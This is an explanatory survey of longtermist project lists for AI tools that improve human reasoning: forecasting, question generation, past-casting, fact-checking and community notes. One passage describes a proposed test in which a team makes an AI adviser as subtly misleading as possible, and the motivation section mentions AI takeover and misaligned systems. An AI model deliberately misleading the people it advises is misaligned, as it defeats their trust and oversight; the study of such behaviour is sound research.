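# Published Project Lists for AI Tools That Improve Human Reasoning Before Transformative AI

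## The published lists and the argument they share

"AI for epistemics" is a label for work on AI tools that help people find out what is true. Epistemics means the ways people and institutions form, check and share beliefs. The tools include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers, programs that analyze arguments, and tests of whether an AI system tells the truth. Much of the interest in them comes from people who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating almost all economically relevant work. Many of these people are longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future. Their chief worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

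Since January 2024, members of this circle have published at least ten lists of tools they want someone to build. The main forerunner is the 2021 paper *Truthful AI*, which is about standards for AI systems that do not lie.

### Ten lists

Here, a project list means a public document in which longtermist or AI safety researchers, or their funders, name several specific things they want someone to build, research or fund. This excludes pitches for a single tool and essays that make a general case without naming projects. The documents that qualify still differ greatly in weight.

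The earliest list is Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI. Finnveden's second piece for Forethought, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), came out that August and concentrates on technical projects. He said this emphasis reflected how the piece came about, not a belief that the social and legal side mattered less. Between the two, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, pitched the field to entrepreneurs in *The most interesting startup idea I’ve seen recently* (2024). His post only just meets the rule, since he called it an invitation to explore and had no worked-out proposal.

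Four more lists date from around spring 2025. Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, posted nine project outlines on a forum, with a summary written by the AI model Claude. He also posted a looser "quick list" of eight points, the last two of which are remarks about the field. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared *Hackathon categories* for a one-day event run by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools. The organisers described the event in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, which Austin Chen also posted to a forum on 14 March 2025. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) appeared the same day. It is a broader list, and epistemic tools make up only a third of its entries.

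Zershaaneh Qureshi then wrote *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an 80,000 Hours introduction for people choosing careers. In late 2025, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) opened a request for proposals. The longest list is Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), an overview of a series. Forethought dates the first part of the series, on collective epistemics, to 25 December 2025.

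| Author | Date | Purpose | Intended builder | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | 3 January 2024 | Help humanity reach correct, well-considered beliefs | Researchers, founders, policy advocates | 7 headed projects in 3 categories |
| Todd | 19 May 2024 | Found organisations that improve forecasting and decisions | Entrepreneurs | 3 kinds of tool, loosely described |
| Finnveden | 23 August 2024 | Advance AI's epistemic abilities ahead of its other abilities | Technical researchers, some inside AI companies | 6 detailed projects |
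| Gooen, outlines | About spring 2025 | Suggest projects in forecasting, evaluation and auditing | Unspecified | 9 |
| Gooen, "quick list" | Uncertain | Share ideas on epistemics and AI strategy | Companies, AI laboratories, researchers | 8 points |
| Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber, *Hackathon categories* | By 14 March 2025 | Give participants something to start from | Small teams with one day | 8 in 3 categories |
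| Forethought | 14 March 2025 | Reduce existential risk by speeding up chosen applications | People already working on existential risk | 9 in 3 clusters |
| Qureshi, for 80,000 Hours | 2025, with later additions | Help readers decide whether to enter the field | A few hundred entrepreneurial people | 6 example tools |
| Coefficient Giving | Opened late 2025 | Fund projects | Grant applicants | Open call |
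| Forethought | 5 February 2026 (overview) | Help people imagine the tools and start building | "Builders and makers" | 19 technologies in 5 groups |

The figures in the last column can't be meaningfully added up, because the items they count vary widely in size. One of Finnveden's headings covers a non-profit that researches important questions with AI, a non-partisan government agency, and consumer products for people facing big decisions. The hackathon's "Honest Friend", a program that criticises a draft without flattering its author, is an eight-hour project.

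The design sketches appear to be the latest list that fits the rule. Later writing has focused on the case for doing this work. For example, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses what changes once AI systems can do much of the building themselves.

### Why build these tools, and why now

Most of the lists share an argument that starts from the speed of technological progress. Todd imagined a hundred years of progress in under five, with people making hard judgement calls under time pressure. His first example was judging the probability that a given AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. 80,000 Hours uses a slower figure, a century of progress in a decade, and infers that decisions that once took years might have to be made within months. Some of the questions would also be new. Finnveden wanted advice on how to treat digital minds, and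 on how nations could coordinate during an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up AI research.

Todd concluded that slightly better decisions could be worth a huge amount in almost any future. The tools can provide that value only if the people making the decisions use them. To address this, he suggested giving political leaders a free version early, so that they would already rely on it for ordinary questions when a major one came up.

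Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, comes from "unforced errors". He reasons that hardly any powerful people want a takeover, but many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, with their confidence matching how often they are right, his probability of takeover "would more than halve". He says much the same about human extinction.

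Finnveden claims that if he knew people's beliefs were going to be well calibrated, his probability of takeover would be less than half what it is now. This is the boldest numerical claim in any of the lists. He does not claim that any tool would halve the risk, because a tool can only raise the chance that people come to hold such beliefs.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that *p* is 20%, *q* is 10%, and people have a 10% chance of reaching good beliefs without extra help. The risk in the other 90% of cases must then be about 21%, since 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 21.1% = 20%. A tool that raised the chance of good beliefs from 10% to 11% would lower the overall risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. That would still be an enormous benefit for one project, but it is far less than halving the risk.

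Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes good beliefs cause the whole difference between 21% and 10%. A world whose leaders judge AI risk accurately probably has better institutions in other ways too, and some of the safety would come from those.

Accurate beliefs do not remove every danger either. Two laboratories can both see the risk and race anyway because each fears that the other will not stop. Forethought therefore lists tools for negotiating agreements and verifying compliance as well as epistemic tools. 80,000 Hours also extends the argument to cooperation, citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war instead of reaching a less destructive settlement because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. The argument covers most catastrophes only if "mistake" includes failures to cooperate.

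Finnveden says one of the best arguments against working on such questions today is that we could wait for highly capable AI to supply the advice. He answers that nobody knows which will come first, AI that can analyse the problems or AI that causes them. In his August list he gave reasons to fear that the AI that causes them will come first. People who build technology usually get quick feedback on what works, and they can often model it precisely. Forecasting, policy and philosophy rely more on messy evidence from many fields, and political bias gets in the way. AI developers can therefore expect easier progress on building technology than on these subjects, though Finnveden admits exceptions to each contrast.

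Delays in rolling out a product could make matters worse. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Qureshi gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example shows how long a useful technology can go unused, but also how fast people can act once an emergency makes the need plain. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that an AI emergency might leave less than a year to respond.

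### Changing the order

The authors therefore conclude that someone should develop particular tools sooner. This approach, differential acceleration, means speeding up helpful AI applications relative to dangerous ones instead of slowing AI as a whole. Forethought thinks commercially obvious products might arrive weeks or a few months earlier, and neglected ones many months or even years earlier, but it does not expect to bring any important application forward by decades.

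Speeding up a tool by a few months can matter if the tool then arrives before the danger it addresses. If a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and the tool that helps people handle it in month 27, bringing the tool forward by four months puts it in place a month before the danger. If the tool was due in month 40, the same speed-up still leaves people exposed for a year. The value of a speed-up depends heavily on the gap between the two arrival dates, and none of the lists includes an estimate of that gap for a specific tool and danger.

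Forethought describes four ways to gain the time:

- collect task-specific data and devise ways to grade performance, so that developers have something to train on and aim at
- write scaffolding, which is software built around a model, such as search steps and prompts, to make it better at one task
- persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on the chosen applications
- remove obstacles outside AI, such as a poor interface or an institution that is not ready to adopt the tool

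A small team can do much of this work without permission, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires agreement among companies or governments. That is a practical advantage, but it is not evidence of which approach would reduce risk more. 80,000 Hours accepts that there is a role for both.

The main objection is that the helpful and dangerous abilities may be hard to separate. A system that forecasts well may also plan well, and 80,000 Hours regards AI that excels at planning as a route to human disempowerment. It judges fact-checkers much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion. Similarly, working out when an existing model's statements are true seemed less risky to Todd than developing new frontier models optimised for forecasting. A separate objection is misuse, and Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep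 power. Both objections apply much more strongly to some tools than to others, so they are better reasons for choosing carefully among the entries than for dropping the whole programme.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours disagree about how many people should do this work. Forethought suggested in March 2025 that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should make it a focus, and thought that more than half might do so later. 80,000 Hours would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people working on it, but notes that Forethought is more optimistic and says that its own view may underrate the area.

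### Agreeing on a method before its verdicts

Another of Finnveden's reasons for haste is that nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support in many controversies. He argued in January 2024 that behind this "veil of ignorance", people with opposing views might agree that a method is reliable and promise to give its results some weight. Once the results are out, anyone they contradict has a motive to deny that the method works. In August he added that people may even welcome a new method before they know its results, because anyone who sincerely holds a belief should expect a good method to support it.

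Finnveden's model for an institution based on this principle is the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that has provided analysis to the United States Congress since the 1970s. A similar body could use AI to advise on policy, and he thinks legislators would accept it more readily before they could tell what it would conclude.

The idea is plausible, though Finnveden considers his arguments about lasting effects less solid than his arguments for the importance of the subject. Agreeing in advance to trust AI advice helps only if people keep to the agreement when they first dislike a verdict, and they are free to withdraw their trust. People are also losing the chance to agree before they know what AI advisers will say because, as *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out, powerful AI advisers already shape decisions across society. That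 later essay adds the hope that an AI adviser which reasons well might recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous and advise against it.

### Finding people to build them

Participants in the 2025 hackathon thought that builders were scarcer than money. According to notes hosted by Manifold from the discussions that followed, funders were less of a problem than in other young fields because "we just don't have shovel-ready uses" for their money. Gooen, however, described AI forecasting in his quick list as a small field with little money and few people who had bold plans.

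The Future of Life Foundation ran its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* to find people to build these tools. The fellowship lasted twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and paid each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000. The foundation described it as a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows were to scope out and build pilot tools for epistemics and coordination, with advice from experts and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, then present their work to possible funders, including the foundation. According to a later exchange on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects have continued, in several cases with the foundation's support, but the foundation was still unsure whether to run more fellowships. Gooen announced on 19 June 2026 that his institute was moving into maintenance mode.

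## Proposals for AI forecasting

The forecasting proposals contain more technical detail than most others on the lists. They centre on AI forecasters, which are AI systems that give probabilities for future events. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* covered both forecasting and "sound reasoning", a wider category that includes fact-checkers. Coefficient Giving was more confident about its plans for forecasting and expected to fund more projects in that area.

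One argument for putting forecasting first is that anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether an essay on strategy was right. Forethought points out that developers can therefore train a system on its own track record. Experimenters can also control what an AI system has seen, which is almost impossible with people. Finnveden argued in his January 2024 list for Forethought that this would let them test methods of reasoning on questions whose answers the system has never seen.

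Coefficient Giving also expected AI forecasters to work on demand, answer many questions at once without getting tired, and keep improving as developers trained models with more computing power. Almost every decision depends on a guess about its consequences, so better forecasts could help in nearly every field. Coefficient Giving therefore welcomed applicants from fields such as weather forecasting and supply chains, even if they had no interest in catastrophic risks.

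Forecasting questions are easiest to score when they are precise and resolve soon, but the questions leaders most need answered are often vague or about the distant future. Many of the proposals are meant to extend forecasting from the first kind of question to the second.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a minister asks whether a law requiring outside safety tests of advanced AI models would do any good. Nobody could score an answer to that question as worded. The table takes the question through six steps, using invented details.

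| Step | The minister's question | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | "Any good" becomes a set of measurable events, such as a developer delaying a release after a failed test | Decomposition tools (Coefficient Giving, Forethought) |
| Evidence search | Software finds similar laws and recent news | Tools that collect comparable past cases (Forethought); credit for useful information (*Hackathon categories*, Gooen) |
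| Probability | The system gives a delay a 70% chance | AI forecasters (Coefficient Giving, Forethought, Todd); prediction games for training them (Gooen) |
| Rationale | A short text explains the 70% | Automated rationales and model builders (Coefficient Giving) |
| Resolution | Another system later checks whether a delay occurred | Automated resolution (Finnveden); resolver agents (Gooen) |
| Score | 0.09 if it occurred, 0.49 if not | Benchmarks (Finnveden, Coefficient Giving) |

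The last row gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 60% gives an average of 0.22, and saying 90% gives 0.25. No other answer gives a lower average than 70%, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and Coefficient Giving had proper rules in mind when it asked for accuracy.

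The honest forecaster's advantage over the one who says 60% is only 0.01 per question, though, so luck can easily hide it. On questions like this one, the advantage would reach two standard errors only after about 340 independent outcomes. Fifty questions about the same war may all depend on one ceasefire, in which case they are not fifty independent outcomes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives this need for large samples as a reason to generate questions automatically.

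### Asking something measurable

Coefficient Giving wanted a tool that breaks a vague prompt, such as "What will be the overall effect of X?", into subquestions about things people can measure. For the minister, one subquestion might be "If parliament passes the law by June 2027, will a failed test lead any of the five largest developers, before the end of 2028, to delay a release by at least 30 days?"

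Conditional forecasts are more useful than unconditional ones. Coefficient Giving observes that a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear policy implications for most people. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax could help someone set the tax.

Conditional forecasts can be hard to use, however. If parliament rejects the law, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed it would pass. The difference between the accidents forecast with and without the law also may not be the law's effect. Parliament might be most likely to pass the law after a frightening accident, in which case accidents would be more common in futures with the law even if it prevented some. A good decomposition tool would have to detect this problem.

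A precise question can also fail to capture what the person wanted to know. For example, a delayed release would show that companies take the tests seriously, but not that the tests prevent harm. Forethought suggests building a tool that explores all the ways a precise version might fail like this.

Splitting up a question can also improve the forecast when the question is already precise. FutureSearch, the AI forecasting company where Bosse and colleagues work, split questions into three to five subquestions, forecast those, and used the results in the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. That is a useful gain, but it's little evidence that software can find the right measurable questions for a minister.

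### Writing and resolving questions automatically

In his August 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden proposed training AI systems to write forecasting questions and later resolve them by finding out what happened. Developers could use the questions to test or train forecasters.

Finnveden liked this project partly because it relies on computing power instead of human expertise. He had in mind the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of computing power tend to overtake methods that build in expert knowledge. His main worry was that 2024's models might not be quite good enough.

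By late 2025, AI agents were good enough for a working system that writes forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles. For each seed, an agent with web access suggested one to seven rough questions, and another agent added exact criteria for resolving them. Further agents graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with top marks were kept, and software then removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 of the 14,073 questions.

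Without web access, models tended to write plausible questions with false premises, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 even though its organisers had already postponed it to 2026.

The team resolved each question by running three AI agents, plus a fourth when the three disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 results and found four errors, so the error rate is probably between 2% and 10%. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

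Stronger models also scored better on the questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who always answered 29% would have scored about 0.21.

A few wrong resolutions can matter at this level of precision. Of the four errors, one was a "yes" that should have been a "no", one was a "no" that should have been a "yes", and two were questions that the system should have cancelled. If 2% of outcomes are reversed, a forecaster who rightly gives each event a 95% chance scores about 0.016 worse on average, slightly more than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The ranking is more reliable than the scores, because the same errors affect every model.

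*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) criticizes AI-written questions from the perspective of a superforecaster (someone with one of the best forecasting records) who also writes questions professionally. The FutureSearch result is compatible with this criticism. The system discarded almost nine in ten of its questions, and outside experts accepted only about 75% of a sample of the rest, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed. Automation has made more progress in writing clear questions than important ones, and Coefficient Giving was right to ask for tests of relevance as well as accuracy.

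Gooen's "resolver agents" are meant for questions with no clean answer, such as whether people will consider a programme a failure. Each question would specify in advance which AI model will judge the outcome, by what method, and what records it must keep. Forecasters would then predict the verdict. This removes arguments about who the judge should be, but forecasters will learn to predict the judge's biases along with the facts. Gooen's design includes sensitivity analysis, which could show whether small changes in the set-up alter the verdict.

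Once forecasting questions resolve, developers can train models on the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model whose calibration improved greatly when trained this way, with synthetic questions added to the data. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on real events and studied how chance affects training. An event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten, so a model learns much less from one outcome than from one solved equation.

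### Past-casting

Past-casting tests a forecaster on past events whose outcomes the experimenters have withheld from it. This avoids waiting for outcomes, which is slow, and impractical for a ten-year forecast. Todd's simple version is to build a language model with data only up to 2023, then train it to predict what happened in 2024.

Testing a forecaster on past events is difficult because later information leaks in. The forecaster needs to read news from before the event, but a publisher may have added a paragraph to a 2022 article in 2024. The choice of question can also reveal the outcome. Someone who asks today whether a particular small bank would fail in 2023 probably chose that bank because it failed.

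Finnveden suggested that researchers could date a source by looking for it in older copies of the web, reading the date in its metadata, or having an AI model guess from the text. They could then compare the methods. An existing system by Danny Halawi and colleagues allowed only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Wikipedia is another option because it keeps dated versions of every article, and Levy gave models a tool for reading them.

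Researchers don't have to date pages perfectly. If they mistake an old page for a new one, the forecaster only loses a source. Mistaking a new page for an old one is worse, but Finnveden thought this might be acceptable if the page is very hard to recognise as new, since it probably reveals little about later events. I would not rely too heavily on that last argument.

 A model may pick up a clue that a human reviewer misses.

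Bosse and colleagues found a partial workaround. They wrote their questions before the events, had an AI agent collect evidence in October 2025, and saved what it found. They could then give the same evidence to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later. Using saved evidence prevents leaks through web search, but a future model could still learn the outcomes in training.

Finnveden's most ambitious idea is to train models on text in chronological order, rather than mixing text from different years as developers normally do. This could produce many models, each trained only on text up to a certain date. In January 2024 he added that developers could insert forecasting questions throughout training and score the model's answers, to train it in forecasting as well.

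Nobody knew how training on data in chronological order would affect a model's general ability. The unusual order might harm it, or might improve it, because a model that is always training on text about later events can rely less on memorisation. Developers who want to show a model the same text several times would also have to choose between finishing all the repeats of older text before starting on newer text and spreading the repeats out. Because developers have to settle the order before an expensive training run begins, Finnveden wanted small trials early.

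He imagined models with no knowledge of the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. For the longer gaps, there would be too little old text, so developers would need synthetic text. A modern model would probably write it, and its knowledge of later events, such as the First World War, could leak into text meant for a model whose knowledge should stop at 1900.

### From tomorrow's news to the next decade

Finnveden expected forecasting systems to learn differently depending on how far ahead they look.

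Data is almost unlimited for short-range questions, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report. Some AI systems can write the questions, others can forecast the answers, and others can resolve the questions by reading the next day's paper. With so much practice, a forecaster can learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

Questions about the next 1 to 12 months provide less data. For these, Finnveden proposes having different systems use different strategies, checking that they do, and seeing which strategies score best. Developers could then teach those strategies to other models. The systems could also consult short-range forecasts, whose reliability researchers would already know.

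He assumed there would be no real outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, so people would have to judge the reasoning. They would use medium-range forecasting to learn which arguments to trust. The lessons would have to make sense to people, because someone can apply "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" to a question about 2040, while a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody understands is much riskier to rely on.

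In another of the laboratory's tests, one team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and others would see whether the people it advised noticed. If those people accepted terrible forecasts, Finnveden would assume that an AI system with hidden aims could also mislead people about the long term.

The scheme depends on lessons from forecasting over months applying to forecasts over decades, and some won't. FutureSearch noticed that plans announced by large institutions almost never happen within three months. A system that learned to bet against announcements would do well on three-month questions but could do badly on ten-year ones, because slow institutions often carry out their plans eventually. Models with old cut-off dates would help expose such errors, which is a strong reason to pursue past-casting alongside the scheme.

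### Reasons behind the number

A minister who receives only a probability of 70% can't tell what would change the estimate. In *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, FutureSearch complains that even top forecasters often publish probabilities on extremely important questions without complete arguments or models. Finnveden saw a similar problem with AI. A system trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful ideas about the world, but its developer would see only the predicted prices.

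Coefficient Giving asked for automated rationales, meaning written explanations of forecasts. It thought that a good forecasting record alone often fails to convince decision-makers, and that rationales could be adapted to people with different backgrounds. They could also make it easier to combine forecasts that draw on different evidence. But a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its forecast.

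Model-building tools would turn a written argument into a causal diagram or a small program that calculates with probabilities, making more of the reasoning explicit. The app SquiggleAI already writes such programs.

In the minister's case, a model might multiply a 30% chance that an AI system has a dangerous flaw, a 50% chance that the tests find it, and an 80% chance that the developer fixes it once found. The result is a 12% chance that the tests lead to a repair. A sceptic who thinks the tests have only a 20% chance of finding the flaw can use that number instead and get 4.8%. The model may still be wrong, but both sides can see which number they disagree about.

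### Credit for useful information

Ben Goldhaber's *Hackathon categories* outlines a proposal called "VoI Forecasting", short for value of information. An AI system makes the forecasts, and people supply opinions and facts that might improve them. The system updates its forecast and gives each contributor a score. After the event, people whose information pointed towards the actual outcome get extra credit.

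The Brier score is one way to calculate that credit. Suppose the system puts the chance of a delayed release at 40%, and an official's information moves it to 70%. If the release is delayed, the score improves from 0.36 to 0.09 and the official earns 0.27. If it isn't, the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.49 and the official loses 0.33. The official can expect to gain only if the true chance is above 55%, which discourages misleading tips. But the official is penalized only after the event, when a false tip may already have influenced the decision.

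Gooen proposed a more general tool that estimates how much a piece of information improves a particular AI system's beliefs. Such estimates could help people choose what to research. He also suggested information hubs that pay contributors according to the value of what they provide, and a database showing who cares about which prediction-market questions and how strongly the questions are related. In his "prediction games", some AI agents would produce information and others would use it in fast-moving markets. Developers could use these games to test and train forecasters without waiting months for real events, though skill in a game may not transfer to real-world forecasting.

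### Scenarios and open-source intelligence

One of Forethought's proposals, "ambient superforecasting", would let people ask for a forecast as easily as they search the web. The system would choose precise versions of the question, find comparable past cases and other evidence, estimate the probabilities, and explain the answer. It would also warn the user when its record on similar questions was weak. Forethought concedes that such forecasts matter most for unprecedented questions, where past cases help least.

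In "Scenario planning on tap", the user describes a situation and a possible action. AI systems then play the main actors, while a "game master" decides what follows from their choices. After hundreds of runs, the system reports common outcomes and turning points. Coefficient Giving also asked for scenario tools but was unsure whether AI could yet manage a coherent real-time wargame.

The frequencies from such runs are less reliable as probabilities than they appear, because adding runs reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the game master's mistaken assumptions. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in an accident, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, but every run could share a wrong assumption, such as that governments act quickly. Forethought suggests trying the method on historical situations and comparing near-term results with other forecasts. It expects slower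 progress here than in ordinary forecasting because the feedback is slower and noisier.

Forethought's third tool, automated open-source intelligence, would analyse publicly available information to help people understand the present. For example, when an AI developer announces that it supports outside testing, the tool would use sources such as financial disclosures and past behaviour to show likely motives and the evidence for each. The tool would lack access to private information, and Forethought admits that it would give people more reason to reveal facts selectively.

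One version would help readers judge conflicting accounts of an event. It would show how strongly the evidence supports each account and let readers enter their own starting beliefs. If the evidence is three times as likely under one account as under the other, a reader who began by giving that account a 50% chance should move to 75%, and one who began at 20% should move to about 43%. They would still disagree, but they could see that the remaining difference came from their starting beliefs.

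### Training data, benchmarks or a service

The proposals differ most over what to build first. Finnveden favoured question generators, past-casting and benchmarks, because he expected general progress in AI to overtake many polished products. Coefficient Giving also wanted better training questions, but it asked applicants to make a strong case for any new accuracy benchmark, since several already existed. Benchmarks based on real events become less useful over time, because later models can learn the answers in training. A system that keeps producing new questions therefore stays useful longer than any single set.

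Todd was more interested in organisations with customers. He advised founders to start with conventional problems in fields such as finance, perhaps as a research service inside a hedge fund or a consultancy that charges less than the largest firms. This would bring in money and build credibility before they turned to decisions about AI.

Some evidence supports the commercial half of this plan. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* estimated that its model's bets would have returned more than 10% in simulated trading on the prediction market Polymarket. Real trading is harder, since large bets move prices. The step from finance to public decisions is less certain. A profitable forecast usually loses its value once everyone knows it, so a trading firm has good reason to keep its best work secret. Todd recognised a trade-off between independence and trustworthiness on one side and money and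 access on the other.

A service like the one Forethought sketched already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a FutureSearch forecast about the period to 2040 that took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A system from Preseen, a company that trades on prediction markets, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording is interpreted. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score these forecasts yet, and forecasters who read the same sources may make the same mistake.

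Paying customers can support a service like that. Open question sets and experiments with old cut-off dates are more likely to need grants, and one source of grants is shrinking. Coefficient Giving had planned to give about $8–10 million through its request for proposals, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project. It stopped taking applications in February 2026 and announced later that month that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than planned.

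## Proposals for checking claims and analysing arguments

Few people consult forecasts. Most people form most of their views from articles, posts and speeches, many of which are written to persuade. Several of the lists therefore propose tools that check such texts, analyse their arguments, or help people who disagree about them.

### How cheap checking could make honesty pay

Forethought makes the most ambitious case for these tools in its article on collective epistemics. It expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people choose to say in public. A society can settle into a self-sustaining pattern of either honesty or lying. If honesty is normal, people frown on deception and think suspected cases are worth investigating, so honesty is usually the best policy. But lying often benefits the liar in a society where it is common, because hardly anyone punishes it. Forethought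 compares this with the way societies differ in corruption.

Whether misleading claims benefit their authors depends partly on how easy the claims are to check. Suppose a misleading claim earns its author 1 point if nobody exposes it and loses them 4 points if somebody does. The author gains on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%, where the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). When a check takes a journalist half a day, most misleading claims will go unexposed. Software that checks a claim for a few cents could raise the chance of exposure well above 20%.

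False alarms weaken the effect. If a tool exposes 30% of misleading claims and never flags an honest one, a speaker loses 0.5 points on average for a misleading claim and nothing for an honest one. If the tool also flags 15% of honest claims, an honest speaker loses 0.6 points on average, so lying is again the better choice. The size of the penalty matters too. A politician whose supporters treat every correction as an attack may lose nothing from exposure, however often it happens.

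Forethought thinks honest societies are safer because unscrupulous people find it harder to gain power by manipulating others, and because everyone can see more easily which actions risk a catastrophe. It also thinks this is a good time to act because new technology can unsettle old habits, though it accepts that AI could make matters worse. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but Forethought gives no example of a society that became more honest because checking claims became easier.

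### One newspaper column

Suppose a columnist attacks the law on outside safety tests that the minister was considering:

> Outside safety tests are a proven failure. A university study found that they miss half of all dangerous flaws. When Norland made them compulsory, a third of its AI companies fled. If parliament copies this madness, our own industry will be gone within two years.

The column and the facts behind it are invented. In the study, researchers hid 20 flaws in one AI system, and testers found 10 of them. The claim about Norland began with a survey by an industry group. A third of the companies that replied said they might move some staff abroad. A newspaper reported that a third were "preparing to leave", and the columnist wrote that they had gone.

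| Tool | What it would do with the column | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add a note: "The survey asked about plans. It recorded no departures." | Readers |
| Fact-checker | Rate the claim about Norland as unsupported | Readers |
| Fact-tracer | Show the route from the survey to the newspaper to the column | Readers |
| Provenance tracing | Show that route with a reliability score for each step | Readers and other software |
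| Rhetoric highlighting | Underline "proven", "fled" and "madness" | Readers, and writers before they publish |
| Reliability tracking | Show how the columnist's earlier predictions turned out | Readers |
| Factual claim identifier | List the claims about the study and about Norland | Readers |
| Argument parser | Bring out the unstated assumption that a test is useless if it misses half the flaws | Readers |
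| Panel of AI critics | Comment in the margin of the draft | Writers |
| Contradiction search | Compare the column with a reader's other opinions | Readers |
| Crux finder | Look for the belief that separates the columnist from a supporter of the law | Two people in dispute |
| Bet-writing tool | Turn the prediction about the industry into a bet | Two people in dispute |

### Notes for every website

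Community Notes is a system on X in which volunteers write notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, discuss its design in *The Making of Community Notes*.

A simple vote would let the larger political side choose the notes. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, X's algorithm instead infers each rater's political position from patterns in the ratings and looks for notes that both sides rate well. A simplified version of the calculation is:

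rating = helpfulness of the note + (slant of the note × position of the rater)

Positions run from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 10% of right-leaning raters approve of note A, while 70% of each side approve of note B. If nine in ten raters lean left, A wins a simple vote by 82% to 70%. The formula splits A's ratings into a helpfulness of 50% and a strong left slant. B gets a helpfulness of 70% and no slant, so B wins.

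AI accounts have also written notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which ones X displays. *World's First AI Community Note* describes an early AI writer built with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation. X ties each AI writer's quota to how often its notes succeed, according to *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026 X began letting contributors ask AI to draft a note, which other contributors then rate and suggest changes to, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

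"Community notes for everything" would offer the same service on any website. *Hackathon categories* divides the work into four steps:

1. Search for information that bears on the text. For the column, this would turn up the industry survey and the newspaper report.
2. Judge how reliable each source is. The survey is better evidence of what companies said than the newspaper's version of it.
3. Predict which information readers would find important. Developers could train a model on notes that succeeded on X, or simulate readers with different biases and have them vote.
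4. Show the result to the reader.

Forethought adds that the prediction should depend on where the text appears, because different sites have different readers. A note could go live as soon as the software predicted broad approval, and readers' reactions would then confirm or correct the prediction. Forethought guesses that a short post would take about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of AI output and cost one to ten cents, which is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader for a post with 10,000 readers.

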